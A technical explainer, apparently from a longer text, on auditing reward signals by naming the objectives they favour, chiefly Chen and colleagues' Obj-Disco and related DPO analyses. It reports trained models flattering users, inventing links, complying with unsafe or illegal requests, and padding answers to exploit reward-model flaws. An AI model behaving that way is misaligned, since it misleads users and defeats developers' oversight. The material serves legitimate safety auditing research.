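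Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). In a second version of the analysis, which starts from groups of similar prompts, the figure was 58 per cent. The researchers expected lower accuracy in this version because many of these groups make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, often too little to change the model noticeably.

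The first analysis found many examples in Dolci of compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard safety tests. The second pointed to flattering users who had speculative ideas about physics, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and linking to resources on sensitive topics. All four behaviours became more common after DPO. The model had invented almost all the links the researchers inspected.

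The same calculation could compare answers that a reward model scores high with answers it scores low, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test this. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also learns from new answers it generates, which may differ from those in any fixed dataset.

### Separating the reward from other causes

In the invented example, the share of answers that praise the user's question rose from 6 to 18 per cent. The reward model may give a bonus for praise, or only for the offers of help that usually come with it. The developer may have added examples for the model to imitate, some of which began with praise. Updates that reinforced some other behaviour may also have increased praise, because both depend on the same weights. Any of these causes could produce the same table, and a smaller p-value would not help distinguish them.

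Side effects can also be easier to find than the intended change. Kempf and colleagues examined a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither pipeline detected this, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers. Both detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, with occasional broken text. These differences were real, but an auditor who mistook them for objectives would conclude that the training had favoured short, broken answers.

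Goodfire's reinforcement learning experiment probably involved a side effect too. The reward came from tasks with checkable answers, so training presumably never rewarded the hurtful remarks about a birthday party that the harmful request asked for. Amplification still made them more common, because the formula uses only the two models' logits, not the reward.

Bhalla and colleagues have stronger evidence about causes because they made their predictions from the training data. They also tested causes more directly by changing the training and repeating it. When they filtered out the fan fiction they had found in the comparisons, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They found many more such stories in the examples the model had earlier been trained to imitate, and suggest that other comparisons had strengthened an existing tendency. General sycophancy was also high before DPO, which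 changed it only slightly. Someone who examined only the final model might have attributed both behaviours to the comparisons.

Even retraining may not change one trait without changing others. Attempts to suppress a single formatting habit, such as bold text, usually also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. The best intervention produced a statistically significant reduction in only one of the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the invented links.

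Stage-wise model diffing, an earlier method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, tracks how an autoencoder's features change over successive rounds of fine-tuning. It tries to separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes in the model, and requires two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets used to train them. The method narrows down the source of a new feature, but it doesn't show whether a reward favoured the behaviour.

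For reinforcement learning, a developer could run a control that keeps the same prompts, imitation examples and optimiser but shuffles the scores among the answers to each prompt. If praise rose just as much in the control, the reward model's preference for particular answers could not explain the rise. However, this requires a second training run. Chen and colleagues use a series of checkpoints from the original run, which shows when each behaviour began to change, although a side effect can also grow steadily during training.

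## Decomposing a reward into named objectives across checkpoints

A change in behaviour does not by itself show what a reward favoured, because imitation and side effects can produce the same change. The developer who ran the training can also score any answer with the reward signal they used. Chen and colleagues' method, Obj-Disco, uses both kinds of evidence. A proposer reads how the answers changed during training and suggests what the model may have been learning. A regression then tests which suggestions help to predict the reward scores. A habit that spread as a side effect should add little to the prediction, unless it accompanies something the reward favours.

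The log-ratio methods had to infer the reward from probabilities. Obj-Disco needs neither those probabilities nor the strength of the KL penalty, because the developer already knows the scores. The developer still lacks a description of the properties that earn those scores.

The inputs are a set of prompts, a series of checkpoints and the reward score of each answer. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, and the answers to one prompt, in checkpoint order, form a response trajectory. Chen and colleagues use four or five checkpoints per training run. For example, they use steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500 for GRPO with open-source reward models.

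The method outputs a short list of weighted objectives. For a Llama model trained on dialogue prompts against a DeBERTa reward model, the list included "increase factual accuracy and correctness of information" (0.66) and "reduce repetitive and looping text generation" (0.17).

### Objectives, weights and error

An objective is a function $r_n(x,y)$ that scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from 0 to 1, where $n$ is the phrase that describes the objective. The scorer is an LLM judge, usually GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For a new objective, a language model first writes a poor, an average and an excellent sample answer, then a rubric with five bands. The judge compares each answer with the samples and rubric, explains its reasoning and gives a whole number from 1 to 10, which corresponds to a point on the 0-to-1 scale. It is instructed to ignore everything about the answer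 except the objective.

The composition function $C$ turns the separate scores into a prediction of the reward. It could be any simple function, but Chen and colleagues mostly use linear regression because its weights are easy to read:

$$r_\phi(x,y) \approx C\big(r_{n_1}(x,y),\dots,r_{n_k}(x,y)\big) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_{n_i}(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

A weight of 0.66 means that raising an answer's score on that objective from 0 to 1, with the other scores unchanged, raises the predicted reward by 0.66. The weights cannot be negative, so a penalty for repetition has to appear as the objective "reduce repetition" with a positive weight.

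The residual is the actual reward minus the prediction. Obj-Error is the root-mean-square residual, with each of the $T$ checkpoints counting equally:

$$\text{Obj-Error} = \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\Big(R^*(x,y)-C\big(r_{n_1}(x,y),\dots,r_{n_k}(x,y)\big)\Big)^2\right]^{1/2}.$$

Here $R^*$ is the reward the developer wants to explain. The goal is to find at most $k$ objectives that minimize this error.

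### Choosing one objective at a time

Testing every combination of objectives would take far too long. With 1,000 candidate phrases, there are about 166 million possible sets of three. Chen and colleagues avoid this with an idea from signal processing called matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993. It approximates a signal, such as a sound recording, by adding a few waveforms from a large dictionary. At each step it picks the waveform that best matches what is left of the signal and subtracts that waveform's contribution.

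Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) point out in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that finding the best combination of waveforms for a signal is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Choosing greedily, one waveform at a time, is much faster but may miss the best combination. In Obj-Disco, the reward replaces the signal and the objectives replace the waveforms.

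In an invented example with two prompts and two checkpoints, the reward is 0.1 plus 0.5 times an answer's score for detail plus 0.2 times its score for praising the user. The developer does not know this formula. The last two columns show the best prediction of the reward from detail alone and the residual.

| Answer | Detail | Praise | Reward | Prediction from detail | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
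| Prompt 1, step 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Prompt 2, step 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Prompt 1, step 100 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| Prompt 2, step 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.04 |

With no objectives on the list, the best prediction is the average reward of 0.45, which gives an error of 0.18. Detail alone reduces the error to 0.089 and praise alone to 0.10, so "more detail" goes on the list first, with a weight of 0.7.

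The residuals are negative at step 0 and positive at step 100 for both prompts, so the reward has risen by more than the extra detail can explain. A reader who compares the two trajectories for changes other than detail will notice that the later answers praise the user. Adding praise to the regression reduces the error to zero, with weights of 0.5 for detail and 0.2 for praise.

The weight for detail falls from 0.7 to 0.5 because the first fit attributed to detail some of the reward that was due to praise. At this step, the original form of matching pursuit would leave detail at 0.7, give praise a weight of 0.16 and still have an error of 0.04. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, 1993) describes a modification that keeps the residual orthogonal to everything chosen so far, which amounts to refitting all the weights after each addition. Obj-Disco also refits its weights, so it is closer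 to this version.

How much each objective contributed to the change in reward during training depends on how much it changed as well as on its weight. Between the two checkpoints, detail rose by 0.2 for each prompt and added 0.1 to the reward, while praise rose by 1 and added 0.2. Praise therefore accounts for two thirds of the increase, although its weight is less than half that of detail.

Refitting cannot separate traits that always occur together. If the judge always scored "longer answers" 0.1 above "detail", the two candidates would predict the reward equally well, and adding the second to the list after the first would not improve the prediction.

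A broad candidate can also hide a narrower one. Suppose the proposer suggests "more engaging answers", and the judge's scores for it are the average of those for detail and praise. Engagement alone would reduce the error to 0.047, so it would go on the list before either of them. If the next pass added detail, the error would fall to zero with weights of 0.4 for engagement and 0.3 for detail, even though praise was not on the list.

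### One pass through the algorithm

The invented example assumed that somebody had already thought of detail and praise. In practice, no dictionary of objectives exists, so Obj-Disco has to generate candidates as it goes. With the usual settings, one pass has five steps:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random, collect each checkpoint's answers and calculate the residuals that the current list leaves.
2. Average the squared residuals over each prompt's trajectory and keep the 25 prompts with the largest averages.
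3. Show their trajectories to the proposer in batches of three, and ask for two candidate objectives per batch.
4. Add each candidate to the list in turn, refit the weights on every checkpoint except the last, and choose the candidate that gives the smallest error on the last one.
5. Check that judges agree on how to score the chosen candidate and that its average score follows a predictable trend. If it passes both tests, add it to the list.

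If the candidate fails either test, the list stays as it was and the next pass begins. The passes continue until the list has $k$ objectives.

#### Where the proposer looks

On the first pass, the prediction is the same for every answer, so the large residuals come from answers with unusually high or low rewards. Later, the largest residuals come from prompts whose rewards the list does not yet explain. If the list already contains "more detail", a prompt where the answers only became more detailed should have small residuals and is unlikely to be among the 25, though it is more likely to be included if the answers also began to praise the user.

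Averaging over the trajectory favours prompts with a persistent error over those with one odd answer. However, a large residual may be unrelated to how answers to the same prompt differ. In the earlier example, the 5 extra points for every answer about poetry would produce large residuals for all poetry prompts without affecting the policy. Subtracting each prompt's average reward beforehand would remove this effect.

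The residual can direct attention only within the 100 prompts drawn, so a pass will usually miss a behaviour that very few prompts trigger.

#### What the proposer reads

Three trajectories from five checkpoints contain 15 answers, few enough for the proposer to read together. The 25 prompts make eight full batches with one prompt left over, so a pass produces at most 18 candidates. The proposer, again usually GPT-4o mini, must describe each objective in five to ten words and name a specific behaviour. Its instructions are to find clear trends "whether good or bad", and they include "Maximize harmful content" as an example of suitable wording. They also list the objectives found so far, and the proposer must suggest something different.

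The proposer's instructions do not mention the reward. They describe the trajectories as a record of how a model's answers change, and the proposer has to say what the model appears to be optimising for. The residuals therefore determine which trajectories the proposer reads, but it has to base its description on the text. It may well suggest a side effect of training, and Obj-Disco uses the reward scores only when it compares the candidates.

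This division of work also makes Obj-Disco unlikely to find a rewarded property that never changes. If a policy was polite in every answer from the start, its trajectories would contain no trend towards politeness for the proposer to describe. The regression could not measure a reward for politeness either, because every answer would have the same politeness score.

#### Why the last checkpoint is held out

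Fitting the weights on earlier checkpoints and comparing candidates on the last one tests whether a relationship found early in training still holds later. In the invented example, suppose an answer from a later checkpoint has a detail score of 0.6, a praise score of 1 and a reward of 0.60. The fit with detail alone predicts a reward of 0.52 and the fit with both objectives predicts 0.60, so this answer also supports adding praise.

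Obj-Disco can't learn a weight for a behaviour that first appears at the last checkpoint. That behaviour would have the same score in all the earlier answers, so the regression would have no variation to fit. Saving checkpoints more often would help only if the behaviour appeared in at least one checkpoint before the last.

After the last pass, Chen and colleagues recalculate the weights using 100 randomly chosen prompts. If an objective's new weight is zero, they usually leave it out of the list they report, so the list may have fewer than $k$ objectives.

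### Testing the chosen candidate

A phrase can predict the reward and still be useless to a developer who can't tell what it means. Chen and colleagues therefore require that an objective be interpretable, meaning that a person who reads the phrase would score answers much as the objective's own scoring function does. The average absolute difference between the two scores must be at most 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale:

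$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big|r_n(x,y)-s_h(x,y\mid n)\big|\le 0.15.$$

Human scores would be expensive, so in practice $s_h$ is the average score from two language models, GPT-4o mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, on 50 random samples. If GPT-4o mini scores an answer 0.8 for praise and GPT-4.1 nano scores it 0.6, their average is 0.7, which differs from GPT-4o mini's score by 0.1.

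GPT-4o mini usually also supplies $r_n$, so its scores are on both sides of the comparison. If it scores an answer the same way each time, the difference is only half the gap between the two models. The threshold of 0.15 then allows the two models to differ by 0.30 on average, or nearly three points on the scale from 1 to 10. The test can reject a phrase that the two models understand very differently, but it allows considerable disagreement.

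The second test concerns the objective's average score at each checkpoint. Chen and colleagues fit a curve to the scores up to one checkpoint, use it to predict the score at the next, and average the squared prediction errors. The average must be at most 0.12 for at least one of four types of curve, which are common in research on how models improve with training:

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
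| Linear | $at+b$ | Rises at a constant rate |
| Logarithmic | $a\ln t+b$ | Rises quickly, then ever more slowly, with no ceiling |
| Power law | $c-at^{-b}$ | Approaches a ceiling $c$ slowly |
| Exponential saturation | $S+g(1-e^{-q(t-1)})$ | Starts at $S$ and approaches $S+g$ quickly |

Suppose the average scores for praise at the first four checkpoints are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A straight line through these scores predicts 0.50 at the fifth. If the actual score is 0.42, the squared error is 0.0064.

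The aim is to separate steady effects of training from random variation between checkpoints. But an average squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35, more than a third of the scale, so only very erratic scores would fail. A score that hardly changes would also pass, because a nearly flat line fits it, so passing doesn't show that the behaviour became more common. The predictions also rest on very little data, since there are only four or five checkpoints and the first prediction uses a single earlier score.

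### Choosing examples for human readers

To make each phrase concrete, Obj-Disco also selects trajectories that show a reader how the behaviour developed. Chen and colleagues start from 100 random prompts and choose a set $E$ of eight trajectories that makes the following total as large as possible:

$$F(E)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{\xi\in E}\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_t(\xi)-f^*(t)\big)^2\Big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sqrt{|E\cap P_j|}, \qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

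In the first term, $u_t(\xi)$ is the objective's score for the answer at checkpoint $t$ in trajectory $\xi$, and $f^*(t)$ is the overall trend. A trajectory contributes 1 before weighting if it follows the trend exactly, and less if it departs from it. The second term rewards variety. A clustering program sorts the trajectories into eight groups of similar texts, $P_1$ to $P_8$. Because of the square root, the first example from a group adds 1 before weighting and the second adds 0.41.

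Suppose two trajectories are candidates for the next place. One follows the trend exactly but comes from a group that already has one example, so it adds 0.71 to the total. The other misses the trend by 0.3 at each of five checkpoints but comes from a new group, and it adds 0.82. The second is chosen because the variety it adds outweighs its poorer fit.

Obj-Disco also builds this set greedily, adding whichever trajectory raises the total most at each step. Because similar examples add less and less to the total, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible total. The search for the objectives themselves has no such guarantee.

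In one published example of the objective "Enhance response completeness", the task is to summarise a Reddit post by someone whose drunk neighbours had woken them. The first checkpoint's summary covers only the writer's need for an idea for a sign to put on the neighbour's door. By the fifth checkpoint, the summary also includes the noise on the fire escape and the request for help with a graphic.

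A single trajectory can be much less regular than the average. In an example for "Provide more concrete examples and details", the question is whether any microbe makes methane from carbon dioxide alone. The third of the five answers is one short paragraph naming one microbe, while the answers before and after it are longer and name several. The examples clarify what the phrase refers to, but you can't tell from them how common the behaviour is, because Obj-Disco selects them partly for following the trend.

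### Setting the number of objectives

The developer chooses $k$, usually without knowing how many objectives the reward contains. Chen and colleagues recommend stopping when a new objective reduces the error by less than a chosen threshold. If the error fell from 0.18 to 0.11, then 0.07, 0.066 and 0.065 as the list grew, a developer might stop after two objectives, because the third reduces the error by only 0.004. Chen and colleagues also suggest stopping when a new objective means much the same as one already on the list.

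In one experiment, Chen and colleagues built a reward from thoroughness, ethical behaviour and clarity, then used Obj-Disco to look for five objectives. The first three closely matched the real ones. The other two were "Strengthen empathetic engagement with users" and "Enhance engagement through personalized follow-up questions", which they regard as related or narrower objectives that the algorithm selected to reduce the remaining error.

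An objective that reduces the average error only slightly can still matter, because it may add a large bonus on a few prompts. A developer concerned about safety may therefore want to look at some objectives beyond the usual stopping point.

### What the method requires

Obj-Disco works with PPO, GRPO or any other algorithm that has an explicit reward signal. Chen and colleagues also apply it to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and use the negative training loss as the reward. Earlier stages of training are harder to analyse because a model that can't yet follow instructions may produce answers too erratic for the proposer to describe.

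The developer must have saved checkpoints during training and still be able to run them. Ordinary training logs are unlikely to be enough, because they rarely contain answers to the same prompt from every checkpoint. Storage is manageable for small models. At two bytes per parameter, five full copies take up about 80 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

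Judging adds to the cost. With five checkpoints, scoring 18 candidates on the answers to the 25 selected prompts takes 2,250 judgements, and using all 100 prompts would take 9,000. A list of three objectives could therefore need roughly 10,000 to 30,000 judgements, including the tests and the final weights, plus extra passes if some candidates fail the tests. Chen and colleagues say they used inexpensive models as the proposer and judge because of this cost, although they acknowledge that these models' errors and biases may affect the results.

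The proposer's suggestions also vary from run to run, so a developer may need to repeat the whole search to see which objectives recur. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither the checkpoints nor the reward scores, so would need the developer's help to use the method.

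## How well the named objectives explain the reward

If a list of named objectives describes a reward well, a policy trained on the list should behave much like one trained on the reward itself. Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco mainly this way. They also asked people to compare the two policies' answers, and they looked for harmful objectives in a reward model meant to measure helpfulness.

### Retraining on the list

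In the retraining test, the weighted list replaces the original reward. An LLM judge scores each answer on every objective, and a new policy trains on the weighted total. The researchers then score the new policy's answers with the original reward $R^*$ and calculate

$$\text{Model-Fit}(t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\hat\pi_t}\big[R^*(x,y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T}\big[R^*(x,y)\big]}.$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ is checkpoint $t$ of the policy trained on the list, and $\pi_T$ is the final policy trained on the original reward. A value of 1, or 100 per cent, means the two policies earn the same average reward.

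In the controlled tests, the original reward was the average of three LLM-judge scores. The scores measured thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries of Reddit posts, and thoroughness, ethics and clarity for dialogue. Other tests used the DeBERTa reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, and a reward model the researchers trained to prefer friendly, witty answers. The policies were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

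Chen and colleagues compared Obj-Disco with two simpler methods of their own. In Zero-Shot, the proposer is given 25 random trajectories and produces the whole list of objectives at once. Iter-Filter, which they based partly on VibeCheck, collects many suggestions, picks from them at random and keeps those that pass the tests for interpretability and trend. These tests are lenient, so the selection is close to random. Comparing Iter-Filter with Obj-Disco therefore mostly measures the benefit of choosing the candidates that best predict the reward.

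Obj-Disco was the only method whose Model-Fit was consistently above 90 per cent in the main tests. Zero-Shot sometimes came close, but its results varied more. Obj-Disco also beat both other methods in most of eight further tests. Each result averages six trials, although these may be three searches, each evaluated on two sets of 100 prompts.

The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Model-Fit doesn't subtract the model's score before reward training. To see how much this can matter, suppose a search in a hypothetical version of the dialogue test finds thoroughness and clarity but misses ethics entirely, so the policy trained on the objectives it found is no more ethical than the untrained model.

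| Policy | Thoroughness | Ethics | Clarity | Reward | Model-Fit | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.733 | 80% | 0% |
| Trained on the list without ethics | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.883 | 96% | 82% |
| Trained on the original reward | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.917 | 100% | 100% |

The list omits one of the three objectives and still achieves a Model-Fit of 96 per cent, while the untrained model already has 80 per cent. In this example, a Model-Fit of 90 per cent would mean that the new policy had made only half of the original improvement. The last column corrects for the starting point. If $M$ is a policy's Model-Fit and $M_0$ is the untrained model's, it gives

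$$\frac{M-M_0}{1-M_0}.$$

Another problem with Model-Fit is that learned reward models' scores have no natural zero. Suppose the untrained model scores 1.0 on average, the policy trained on the list scores 1.6, and the original policy scores 2.0. Model-Fit is then 80 per cent, but adding 10 points to every score would raise it to 97 per cent without changing any policy's behaviour. The share of the gain over the untrained model would be 60 per cent in both cases, so it is better for comparing reward models.

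Model-Fit can also exceed 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't penalise this, because they think it suggests the list is a strong proxy for the reward. But a policy can score higher by exploiting the reward model's flaws more fully. In the router example, the policy trained with β at 0.5 mostly gave complete answers and scored 4.22 on average, while the one that padded 99 per cent of its answers scored 4.99. If the first were the original policy and the second came from training on a list, Model-Fit would be 118 per cent, even though the two policies behave very differently.

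Chen and colleagues summarise these results by saying that Obj-Disco captures more than 90 per cent of "reward behavior". This figure is a ratio of average rewards, not the share of objectives that the list contains or the share of variation in scores between answers that it predicts. Retraining also can't show which of several lists is the right one, because different rewards can produce the same policy.

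### What people could recognise

Chen and colleagues recruited 16 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether two policies write similar answers, because a high Model-Fit doesn't show that they do. Each participant saw a prompt and an answer from the policy trained on the original reward, then chose the most similar of four other answers, judging by style, tone and content.

| Source of the answer | Chosen as most similar |
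|---|---|
| Policy trained on Obj-Disco's list | 35.6% |
| Policy trained on Zero-Shot's list | 27.1% |
| Untrained model | 20.6% |
| Policy trained on Iter-Filter's list | 16.7% |

Random choice would give each source 25 per cent. Obj-Disco's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the calculation seems to treat all 480 judgements as independent. Each person made about 30 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported 4.3 percentage points either way. Iter-Filter's policy ranked below the untrained model, so training on badly chosen objectives may produce a worse imitation of the original policy than no training at all.

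Participants chose some other answer nearly two thirds of the time. This is weaker evidence against the named objectives than it seems, because one policy can give very different answers to the same prompt. A fifth option, a second answer from the original policy, would have shown how often people can match two answers from the same policy. If they could do so only 40 per cent of the time, 35.6 per cent would be an excellent result.

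Chen and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that the objectives cause the policy's behaviour. Training on the list is an intervention, so it is a stronger test than a correlation. But it tests the list as a whole, and a list with one useful objective and two irrelevant ones could still do well. Leaving out one objective at a time and retraining would show which of them matter.

A second study tested whether the example trajectories make an objective's meaning clear. Twenty people saw four trajectories and tried to pick the right objective from four descriptions. They succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5 per cent with random ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The improvement is real but small. If people either recognised the objective or guessed, they recognised it in about 20 per cent of cases, since $0.20+0.80\times0.25=0.40$. GPT-4o mini wrote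 the wrong descriptions and was instructed to make them unrelated to the right one, so similar objectives would presumably be harder to tell apart.

In a third study, 15 people scored single answers on an objective, using a rubric and examples like the LLM judge's. Their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with the judge's, so a linear fit on the judge's scores would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that their automatic check captures interpretability only partially. The weights also depend on the judge, so a weight of 0.66 for "factual accuracy" applies to what GPT-4o mini scores as factual accuracy.

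### Harmful objectives in a helpfulness reward

The safety case study used an open-source helpfulness reward model based on GPT-2. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, then trained it using GRPO with the helpfulness reward. The prompts came from the part of that dataset meant for teaching harmlessness, which contains many requests that invite a harmful answer, so the most helpful answer can also be the most dangerous.

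In the run that Chen and colleagues chose as representative, Obj-Disco listed three objectives:

- "Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses" (0.35);
- "Increase response length and verbosity" (0.27);
- "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08).

The researchers repeated the search 34 times and had an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, flag any objective that was clearly misaligned. The table gives the number of runs with at least one such objective. The p-values are for the comparison with Obj-Disco.

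| Method | Runs with a misaligned objective | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 | 58.8% | |
| Choice from a list of 15 | 15 of 34 | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 11 of 34 | 32.4% | 0.051 |
| Choice from a list of 3 | 8 of 34 | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Iter-Filter | 7 of 34 | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Zero-Shot with 3 prompts | 2 of 34 | 5.9% | under 0.001 |
| Zero-Shot | 0 of 34 | 0% | under 0.001 |

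Obj-Disco found nothing misaligned in 14 of the 34 runs, and several of the other methods found something misaligned in theirs. These figures are less impressive than the claim in the conference summary, where Chen and colleagues write that Obj-Disco "consistently caught" the model becoming more permissive about illegal activities and that other methods failed to detect this.

The 58.8 per cent also covers much more than permissiveness, because the judge could flag objectives for seven kinds of problem, including discrimination, misinformation, deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues publish four runs in full, and only the representative one lists permissiveness about illegal acts. Another lists "Amplify biased and prejudiced language usage" (0.10) alongside "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" (0.03). A policy could discuss crime more freely while endorsing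 it less, but a developer who saw only one of these two runs would get quite a different impression depending on which one it was.

The judge read only the objectives, not the policy's answers, so a run counted as a success if its list contained a phrase that sounded harmful. The researchers inspected the final policy's answers by hand and confirmed that the behaviours Obj-Disco had named were present, but this doesn't show that the reward model favoured them. The evidence for that is the regression weight, which was only 0.08 in the representative run. A more direct test would be to score counterfactual pairs with the reward model, each pair containing a refusal and a compliant answer to the same illegal request.

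The 58.8 per cent is not recall, because nobody knows how many misaligned objectives this reward model has. A proposer that favoured alarming phrases could raise the figure without finding anything more, although the regression would reject many of its suggestions.

#### Repeating the search

A developer could run the search several times and combine the lists. If the runs were independent, the probability that three of them all miss would be

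$$0.412^3\approx0.07.$$

The reported 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 42.3 to 75.4 per cent, so the probability that three searches all miss every misaligned objective could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 19 per cent. The probability of missing a particular objective can be higher. If a search named permissiveness, for example, in only a quarter of runs, three searches would all miss it 42 per cent of the time.

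The runs aren't fully independent because they all use the same checkpoints, proposer and judge. Repeating them reduces the effect of an unlucky choice of prompts or wording, but every run will miss any behaviour that the proposer doesn't recognise. To find such a behaviour, the developer would need a different proposer.

### The comparison with fixed lists

The comparison with the list of 15 is the most direct evidence on whether open-ended discovery is worth the effort. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in five more runs out of 34 than the list did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is −9 to +38 points, so the list might be slightly better or Obj-Disco much better. If the true difference is 15 points, each method would need about 180 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

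According to the paper's appendix, a language model wrote the list, although Chen and colleagues describe it as manually curated, in contrast to open-ended discovery. The researchers showed the proposer three trajectories at a time, asked for two objectives, and kept those that passed the tests for interpretability and trend until they had 20. Each run then drew 3 or 15 of the 20 at random and selected among them using the usual regression.

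These "fixed" lists are therefore products of open-ended discovery, and their author had already seen how the policy changed during training. We can't tell from the experiment whether a list written by a person beforehand would do better or worse. It might do worse because the person wouldn't have seen those changes. But it might do better because a safety team would very likely put compliance with illegal requests near the top of its list, particularly when a reward for helpfulness is used with prompts that ask for harm.

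It does suggest something about where the list of 15 fell short. The published examples include at least three phrases that the judge would probably flag:

- "Amplify speculation and guessing in uncertain contexts";
- "Increase normalization and casual framing of unethical behavior";
- "Amplify normalization of controversial or offensive content".

If exactly three of the 20 phrases in the pool were misaligned, a random draw of 15 would include at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. Only 44 per cent of the runs ended with a misaligned objective, so most of the failures must then have come from the selection step, which selected other phrases that predicted the reward better. With a draw of three phrases, however, 60 per cent of the lists would have contained no misaligned phrase.

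### What each part of the method contributes

Obj-Disco directs the proposer towards prompts whose rewards the current list of objectives explains badly. When the researchers chose prompts at random instead, the share of runs with a misaligned objective fell from 58.8 to 32.4 per cent. The p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the drop is large, and two of the four published runs with random prompts produced little besides variations on detail and length.

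One of those random runs also listed "Increase factual specificity about poisons" (0.23), which the researchers did not count as misaligned. They had told the judge to be conservative and to treat greater specificity as harmless unless the phrase clearly promoted harm. A stricter reader might have counted it, so the comparison depends partly on the judge's threshold for misalignment.

The evidence for using a series of checkpoints is weaker. A version of Obj-Disco that used only the first and last checkpoints often had a lower Model-Fit in a controlled dialogue test. In the safety case, it found misaligned behaviour in one of four runs, compared with three of four for the full method. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the full method would occur about 24 per cent of the time. The classification is debatable too. One run with two checkpoints listed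 "Decrease cautiousness and safety-oriented disclaimers", and another listed "Increase explicitness in addressing sensitive topics". Counting both as misaligned would give the two-checkpoint version two runs out of four, compared with three for the full method.

Other choices mattered less. Replacing the linear regression with gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) or a small neural network gave similar Model-Fit scores. Showing the proposer 10 or 25 trajectories at once instead of 3 also made little difference. Asking for two candidates per batch worked better than asking for one, as you would expect if good suggestions depend partly on luck.

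### How a good average can hide a rare objective

Obj-Disco chooses objectives by how much they reduce the average error, which puts rare objectives at a disadvantage. Suppose that a list leaves a typical error of 0.100, and that the reward model also has an unlisted incentive worth 0.3 on 1 per cent of prompts. If this incentive is unrelated to the other errors, the total error is

$$\sqrt{0.100^2+0.01\times0.3^2}\approx0.104.$$

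A developer who stops adding objectives when a new one reduces the error by less than 0.005 would never add this incentive. Retraining wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the incentive contributes at most 0.003 to the average reward. If the original policy averages 0.8, a new policy that never shows the behaviour would still have a Model-Fit of 99.6 per cent.

The search can also miss such an objective at several earlier points. Each pass starts from 100 random prompts, and the probability that none of them triggers the incentive is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. Over three passes this falls to 5 per cent. The focus on residuals helps once a relevant prompt enters the pool, because its error is unusually large and it will probably be among the 25 that the proposer reads. But the proposer sees that prompt in a batch with two ordinary ones and has to suggest objectives that fit a trend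 across all three.

A candidate objective that does name the rare behaviour must then reduce the error more than broader candidates do. An objective that reduces the error from 0.104 to 0.095 by describing tone slightly better will beat one that reduces it to 0.100 by describing a dangerous exception. Even a successful candidate could be dropped in the final fit, which uses another 100 random prompts. There is a 37 per cent chance that those prompts would contain no example of the behaviour, leaving the regression with little or nothing from which to estimate the objective's weight.

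The safety case doesn't test this situation, because the researchers used a dataset full of requests that invite harm. The same incentive would have been much harder to find among ordinary questions about cooking and homework. A developer can make a rare behaviour common within the sample by searching one group of prompts separately, but only if they already suspect something about that group.

A good overall fit means that the list of named objectives accounts for most of what the reward does on most prompts. The list could still miss a large incentive on a few prompts, include phrases that don't name the property that earned the reward, or fit a different set of prompts poorly. A good fit may be enough for a developer who wants to understand the main effects of a reward model, but it is not enough to certify the reward as safe.

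### Repairing the list

Named objectives have a practical advantage over a list of 2,048 weights, because a developer can edit them. In one run of the safety case, Obj-Disco found "Increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions", with a weight of 0.52. Chen and colleagues replaced it with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice" and used GRPO to train a policy on the amended list. They then ran Obj-Disco ten times on the new policy, and none of the resulting lists contained a misaligned objective.

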